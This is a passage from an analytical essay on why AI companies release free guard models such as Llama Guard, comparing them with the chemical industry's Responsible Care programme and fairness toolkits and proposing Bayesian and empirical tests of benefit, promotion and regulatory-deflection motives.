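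Individual cases can sometimes show which account is right. Bertrand and colleagues describe how the Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sent regulators comments copied word for word from the lobbying material of a power company that had given it money. Its director later said that the branch had to support the company's positions in return for the money. A leaked document from the oil company Mobil's foundation goes further by giving reasons for most of the foundation's 1994 grants under the heading "Benefits to Mobil". The reason given for supporting one science academy was that it might challenge the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) "behind-the-scenes".

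Researchers could repeat part of this study for AI, because companies' comments to agencies such as NTIA are public. They could also look at comments from nonprofits that AI companies fund. But a free download, unlike a grant, leaves no public record of who received it.

### Chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme after the Bhopal disaster, was supposed to change how members ran their own factories, unlike corporate charity, which helps other people with their problems. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member of the trade association described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and in the 1990s the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

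*The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists three ways a self-regulation programme can fail. The worst polluters may join to hide behind the other members' reputation. Companies may join and then make little effort. And companies that do nothing may still benefit from the industry's better image.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using data on 3,606 factories from 1987 to 1996. They could do this because many chemical companies never joined, and larger users of toxic chemicals had to report their releases to the EPA whether or not they were members.

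To compare factories fairly, King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then calculated how much pollution to expect from a factory of a given size and line of business, and scored each factory by how far it was above or below that level.

Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join, as were larger and better-known companies. King and Lenox found no evidence that members then improved faster than non-members. One of their methods suggested that members improved more slowly, and another showed no reliable difference.

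In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger pointed out weaknesses in both methods. The first did not correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. If companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to get help, members will look bad even if the programme works. The second method relied on the few factories that changed status, and on unreliable figures for changes in production. A factory whose output fell by 20% might report the new level as 0.8, 8 or 80.

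The economists corrected for companies' choices about joining by using information about each company's other factories. Suppose neighbours pressure Dow into cleaning up a factory in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway. That makes Dow's factory in Louisiana more likely to be in the programme, although the New Jersey neighbours don't directly affect pollution in Louisiana. The economists could estimate the programme's own effect by using only this sort of outside influence on membership. The method fails if a cleaner process developed in New Jersey also makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana.

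The study covered 2,735 factories from 1988 to 2001. In a simple comparison, members' factories released about 20% more toxic air pollution per employee. After the correction, the gap shrank to between 3% and 5%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The 95% confidence interval for the programme's effect ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, so a large reduction is unlikely. In versions of the analysis that let the effect vary over time, members polluted 7% to 9% more, which would cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The number of employees is an imperfect measure of output, but adjusting for factory size in other ways also gave no evidence of a reduction.

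This result agrees with King and Lenox's on pollution. But the two economists who produced it also found, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), that Responsible Care reduced accidents. Companies may have tried harder to prevent accidents because an explosion is more visible than a slow leak and, as Bhopal had shown, can damage the whole industry's reputation. A study that measures only one kind of harm can therefore miss a benefit.

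These results describe the programme before 2002, when members did not need outside certification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that more successful programmes often have third parties check compliance. Citing a federal report, King added that the unfavourable research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

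Among the AI projects, the SAFE proposal for reporting incidents is the most like Responsible Care, because members would accept duties about their own conduct with little enforcement. To test guard models, a researcher could compare deployers who use one with deployers who don't. The researcher would have to collect the data, because there is no public record of harmful chatbot replies like the EPA's record of toxic releases. The comparison could also be biased because deployers choose whether to install a guard. A careful company that installs one may have few harmful replies for other reasons, and another company may install one because its chatbot already gives many harmful replies.

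### How developers used free fairness toolkits

The closest precedent for free guard models is the free fairness toolkit, which checks whether an AI model treats some groups of people worse than others. Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of men's loan applications and 40% of women's. A toolkit can report the gap of 20 percentage points, or that women's approval rate is two thirds of men's. It may also include methods for changing the data or the model to reduce the gap.

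IBM released its free AI Fairness 360 toolkit under the permissive Apache licence in September 2018. It announced the toolkit together with a paid cloud service that checked companies' models for bias. Developers later publicised several guard models alongside products in the same way. Google and Microsoft also published free fairness tools.

The bank has to decide what gap is acceptable and which definition of fairness to use, much as the pet shop has to write a policy for its guard model. A toolkit cannot determine either. For instance, a model may approve men and women at equal rates overall but at unequal rates among those who would repay the loan, or the reverse.

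Researchers studied the toolkits mostly by talking to their intended users. *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (Lee and Singh, 2021) compared six toolkits and gathered practitioners' views through a focus group, interviews and a survey. It found several gaps between what the toolkits could do and what practitioners needed. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) had practitioners think aloud while they worked with the toolkits, and followed this with a survey. Thinking aloud can reveal problems that people forget or leave out when they describe their work afterwards.

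*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) came closer to an experiment. The researchers asked 30 practitioners to develop a model and examined how toolkits affected their approach. The toolkits had good and bad effects, and much depended on the practitioners and their organisations. A toolkit can remind a developer to check for unfairness, but a developer who treats its measurements as a complete list may overlook harms it does not measure.

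The samples in such studies are small, and developers who volunteer for them probably care more about fairness than most. None of the three studies measured whether a bank's customers received fairer decisions after the bank adopted a toolkit, or examined whether IBM gained customers or influence over regulation. The closest precedent therefore provides evidence about use, but almost none about promotion or deflection.

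Guard models are well suited to this kind of study, which requires only the software and some willing developers. A researcher could ask the pet shop's developer to install Llama Guard, then watch whether they choose a sensible cut-off and write the code that blocks an unsafe reply.

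## Which evidence would tell the readings apart?

Evidence distinguishes two readings only if it is much more likely under one than under the other. Much of the evidence about free safety tools fits the critics' reading about as well as the defenders'. For example, watching a developer install Llama Guard would show how well people use the tool, but not why Meta released it or whether another guard would have done the same job.

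### Why a blog post barely moves the odds

Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. New evidence changes them like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance, or odds of 1, that a company released a guard model mainly to promote its chat model. The company then publishes a blog post about making AI safer for everyone. It would almost certainly publish such a post whether it mainly wanted promotion or mainly wanted to protect people. With invented chances of 99% and 95% for these two cases, the post multiplies the odds by 1.04, which raises the probability from 50% to 51%.

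The table applies the same calculation to other evidence, starting from 50% each time. All the chances are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if promotion was the main aim | Chance if it was not | Ratio | New probability of promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post about making AI safer | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 51% |
| A million downloads in a month | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Internal memo ordering staff to hold a finished guard until a product launch | 20% | 1% | 20 | 95% |
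| A full search of the files finds no such memo | 80% | 99% | 0.81 | 45% |

The download count barely helps tell the readings apart, because both a famous brand and a useful tool attract downloads. A memo ordering promotion would be strong evidence of marketing, because a company with no interest in promotion would hardly ever write one. Failing to find such a memo is much weaker evidence against marketing, since most companies that wanted promotion wouldn't put the order in writing.

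Weak evidence can add up, but only if the pieces are independent. Ten blog posts from one press office are closer to a single piece of evidence. Ten independent pieces with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 6, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 86%.

### Eight tests

All three claims can be true of the same release, so each of these tests checks whether one claim is true or false, independently of the others.

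| Test | Claim | Expected if the claim is true | Expected if it is false | Data needed and who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Deflection | Guards come out before regulatory events more often than the maker's other products do | Guards follow the same calendar as other products | Release dates and official calendars (public); launch plans (developer) |
| Rival models | Promotion | Deployers who install the guard move to its maker's chat model | They keep the chat model they had | Choice of chat model over time (deployers, hosting companies) |
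| Internal version | Benefit | The free guard nearly matches what the developer runs itself | It is much worse | Both models and records of internal use (developer) |
| Upkeep | Promotion | Work stops when the maker drops the related product | Work continues, or someone else takes over | Code history (public); staff assignments (developer) |
| New protection | Benefit | Many adopters had no filter or a worse one | Most already had one as good | Earlier and current filters (deployers) |
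| Spending and staff | Promotion | Marketing staff set the goals, and publicity takes much of the budget | Safety staff set the goals, and most money goes to data and upkeep | Budgets and staff lists (developer) |
| Independent governance | Promotion | The maker keeps control of the licence and new versions | An outside body can change the tool and publish bad results | Charters and licences (public); each donor's share of funding (the body, donors) |
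| Lobbying | Deflection | The company cites the tool against rules aimed at risks it does not reduce | The company cites it only where it is relevant, with accuracy figures | Filings (public); private meetings (companies, officials) |

Compatibility with rival models is weak evidence on its own, so the rival-models test concerns whether a safety tool discourages deployers from switching models. A laboratory could look for a less obvious tie between Llama Guard and Llama by giving the tool unsafe replies from several chat models. If Llama Guard caught 80% of those from Llama and 50% of those from Qwen3, deployers would have a safety reason to choose Llama, whether or not Meta intended this.

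The protection a new tool adds has to be measured separately for each kind of harm. In the test by Harsh and colleagues, EthicalEye, a small free classifier, caught 89.5% of the harassment, while Llama Guard 4 caught 18.6%. For violence, EthicalEye caught 18.6% and Llama Guard 4 caught 80.7%. A forum that replaced EthicalEye with Llama Guard 4 would therefore catch more violence but less harassment. It might still prefer Llama Guard 4, because EthicalEye wrongly flagged almost half of the safe samples.

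A weak free version is only partial evidence against the benefit claim, since it can still help a deployer who had no safety tool. The governance test can mislead in the company's favor, since a company may hand over a project simply because it has stopped caring about it. Stronger evidence would be the new owner doing something the company disliked, such as publishing an unflattering comparison.

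### The timing test worked through

The first Llama Guard came out in December 2023 and Mistral's Shieldstral in August 2026, 971 days later. Suppose a researcher picks eight regulatory events between those releases, such as votes and consultation deadlines, and marks the 30 days before each. If these 30-day periods don't overlap, they cover about 25% of the days.

Of 12 releases that had nothing to do with the events, three would land in a window on average. The probability that seven or more would do so by chance is

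P(7 or more) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(12−k), for k = 7 to 12, ≈ 0.014,

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k releases out of 12. A result like that would occur about 1.4% of the time.

This does not mean that there is a 1.4% chance that the companies are innocent, because Bayes' rule also requires the chance of the result if companies do time their releases. Suppose that companies trying to influence regulators would put half their releases in the windows. They would get exactly seven out of 12 about 19% of the time, compared with 1.1% for companies that ignore the events. Seven would therefore be about 17 times as likely under deliberate timing, which would raise a 50% probability of deliberate timing to 94%. If only three releases landed in the windows, that result would be about a fifth as likely under deliberate timing, and the probability would fall from 50% to 17%,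 so the test can also count against the deflection claim.

The main confounder is that safety tools often ship with new chat models. Suppose companies prefer to launch products in spring and autumn, when legislatures are also busy, so that half of all chat-model launches fall in the windows. If every guard comes out with a chat model, then without any political motive, six of the 12 guards would fall in the windows on average, and seven or more would do so 39% of the time.

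A researcher can reduce this problem by comparing guards with the same companies' other releases, such as coding tools. If half of those also fall in the windows, the guards' timing needs no special explanation. Measuring the delay between the release of each chat model and its guard would also help. If a company rushed out guards before votes, the delays should be shorter at those times.

The researcher also has to choose the events before looking at the releases. Meta launched Purple Llama in the same week that EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, and a critic who chose the events afterwards could easily set the time windows to include that coincidence. Washington, Brussels and the American states hold so many hearings, summits and consultations that almost any date is close to one. The researcher should exclude events that companies could not have foreseen.

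A single company has very few releases to analyze. If three of Meta's four generations of Llama Guard had landed in windows covering a quarter of the days, chance alone would produce a result at least that strong about 5% of the time. Pooling several companies gives more data, but companies that don't time their releases could then mask one that does.

### Four studies that outsiders could run

A researcher can decide at random who gets help with the tools, but can't withhold the tools themselves from a comparison group because they are already free. Suppose 600 small deployers without a guard model agree to let the researcher test their chatbots. A third get no help, a third get a link to a guard model with instructions, and a third get the link and a day of an engineer's time. Six months later, the researcher sends the same 200 harmful requests to every chatbot.

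Say that 10% of the first group have installed a guard on their own, and their chatbots give 30 harmful replies on average. In the group with an engineer, 60% have installed one, and the average is 20. The second group's installation rate is 50 percentage points higher and its average is 10 replies lower, so each extra installation prevented about 20 harmful replies. Comparing whole groups avoids the bias that arises because careful companies are more likely to install a guard. The calculation works only if the engineer improves nothing else about the chatbot.

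If hardly any small deployers in the group that received only a link installed the guard, the obstacle would be the work of installing it, not the price.

The same trial could test whether a free safety tool promotes its developer's chat models. The researcher could randomly assign deployers to Llama Guard or Qwen3Guard and check a year later which chat model each deployer used. If 20% of the Qwen3Guard group used Llama, the researcher would need about 290 deployers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% in the Llama Guard group. ROOST has the contacts to recruit deployers, but OpenAI and Google helped found it, so a university should probably analyse the results.

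**A survey of deployers** should sample businesses that have a public chatbot, because a list of people who downloaded a guard would leave out businesses that never downloaded one. The most useful question is which filter the deployer used before its current one. People can answer that more reliably than what they would have done if Llama Guard had never existed. With 400 randomly chosen respondents, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. The larger risk is that companies without any filter would decline to answer.

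An **event study** compares a measure shortly before and after an event. Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard came out months after the chat models they were built from, so a researcher could separate the guard's effect from that of the chat model's launch. If downloads of gpt-oss rose in the eight weeks after its guard appeared, while downloads of other open models did not, that would support the promotion claim. However, noise in download counts could produce the same pattern.

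**Text matching of filings.** A researcher could use software to find every passage that mentions a safety tool in the 332 public comments to NTIA, along with the company's requests in the same filing. Two readers who don't know which company wrote a passage could judge whether the tool reduces the risk the proposed rule addresses. The researcher could then search official reports for unusual phrases from those passages, much as Bertrand's team matched comments with rules. If companies without free tools asked for the same leniency and agencies treated their arguments the same way, the tools probably made little difference. This method would miss what companies told officials in private.

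### What could evaluators inside the companies check?

None of these studies would reveal budgets, staff lists or internal models. A few outsiders have recently gained access to such information. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced access similar to an employee's for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI then reached with four organisations in November.

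Both programmes mostly concern the danger that a company's own AI systems will misbehave, and neither is meant to examine free safety tools. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends starting with how internal AI agents are monitored, the limits on what they can do, and the alignment of the models. It recommends that later assessments cover more. The access it describes includes interviews, internal messages and records of decisions, which would also help with several of the eight tests.

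Evaluators could probably get data on spending and staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed internal data that included headcount and training compute. With similar access at Meta, an evaluator could find out what happened to the people who built Llama Guard.

Publishing the answer could be harder. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. This reason would apply less to free tools, because a competitor would learn very little from knowing that eight people maintain a guard model.

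Someone inside OpenAI could easily do the internal-version test by running gpt-oss-safeguard and Safety Reasoner on the same messages. But *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If such terms covered Safety Reasoner, the comparison could go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. Transluce also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's and that OpenAI decides whether to grant more. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

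Motive is the hardest thing to check. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, another of the four organisations. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer mentioned that the marketing department had chosen a guard's launch date, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Charnock and colleagues add that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places evaluators can't see.

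In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme fell far short of OpenAI's promise. A short questionnaire might answer questions about free tools better than either programme. METR used a detailed one for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic took part. METR could add three questions to it: whether the company runs its free guard in its own products, how many people maintain it, and who chose its release date.

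Developers could also make their promises easier to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify or refute. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where good measurements barely exist. It is much simpler to make checkable claims about a free guard. For example, a company could state that it runs the published version in its own chatbot and will pay five engineers to maintain the guard until the end of 2028.

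*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* suggests that six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done. An auditor could then check the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI developers, from a time-limited check to continuous verification that should withstand deliberate deception. Checking a promise to keep five engineers on a project would require only one of the lower levels.

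### Scoring three cases

The next table applies the eight tests to Meta's Llama Guard and related tools, to OpenAI's work with ROOST, and to the Nvidia-led alliance.

| Test | Meta | OpenAI with ROOST | Nvidia-led alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Unknown | Unknown | Supports deflection: it launched three days after the letter against restrictions |
| Rival models | Mixed: works with any chatbot, but the licence requires advertising for Llama | Counts against promotion: works with any chatbot, with no advertising rule | Mixed: members share tools, but several depend on Nvidia's software |
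| Internal version | Unknown | Supports benefit: close to Safety Reasoner on text, by OpenAI's figures | Mostly unknown, though Uber runs ADR itself |
| Upkeep | Supports promotion: no new Llama Guard after Llama 4 | Unknown | Unknown: too new |
| New protection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Spending and staff | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Independent governance | Supports promotion: Meta controls the licence and new versions | Mixed: ROOST has its own board, but OpenAI controls new versions of the guard | Mixed: a nonprofit hosts it but also campaigns for open models |
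| Lobbying | Weakly supports deflection: Meta cited the tools while opposing required tests | Unknown | Supports deflection: one post presented the tools and opposed restrictions |

Of the 24 entries, 13 are unknown or mostly unknown. The White House study gave a company zero when its scorers found no evidence, which made sense for a study of what companies disclose. Here, that rule would give the same score to a company that spends a lot on upkeep but never mentions it and a company that spends nothing.

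Adding up each column would also be misleading, because the tests concern different claims and differ in strength. A total would count the alliance's launch date and launch post separately, though they are largely the same evidence, since Nvidia chose the date and wrote the post as part of one campaign. OpenAI's blank entries are not a reason to rate it above Meta, which has had more years to abandon a tool or cite one to an agency.

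Two rows, on company spending and on new protection, have no information for any case. Only the companies can say what they spent, but deployers know what they used before, so surveying them could begin to fill the row on new protection without any developer's permission.

### Does motive matter if the tool works?

A customer whom a filter protects from dangerous advice has no reason to care why Meta published the filter. The pet shop shouldn't care much either when it chooses between two filters today, because it can test both on its own messages and install the better one. On this view, research into launch dates and marketing budgets distracts from measuring what the tools do.

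The objection is right about a tool's present effects, but a deployer also depends on later upkeep, which the developer's motive helps to predict. Suppose two guards each catch 80 of every 100 harmful messages now, and in three years would still catch 80 if maintained but only 58 if not. One company released its guard to sell a chat model that it may soon replace, and the chance that it will maintain the guard for those three years is 30%. The other company's chance is 70%. The expected catch after three years is about 65 for the first guard and 73 for the second, although a test today would show no difference. These figures are invented, but the shop faces a similar choice whenever it picks a guard it does not plan to check again.

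Motive also affects candour, because a company that released a guard to gain credit has a reason to keep quiet about the guard's failures. Outsiders can measure how much an open guard catches, but they have to take the company's word about internal use, staffing and plans.

A public account can differ from a private one without being false, as a case from another subject shows. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August 2026 said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which had access to both, calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was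 low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer could similarly describe a guard as "improved" without saying how much it still misses.

Still, motive is only a rough guide. A company that profits from a guard has reason to maintain it while the profit lasts, whereas a well-meaning charity can run out of money. Publishing a guard's weaknesses can also be good publicity. Direct evidence, such as a funded promise of upkeep or a published failure rate, should count for more than a guess about why the company acted.

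Motive also matters more when a decision is harder to reverse. If Meta neglects Llama Guard and the pet shop notices, the shop can replace it fairly quickly. A legislature that dropped a bill because free guards seemed to make it unnecessary might need years to pass another, so it has more reason than the shop to ask why Meta released the guard.
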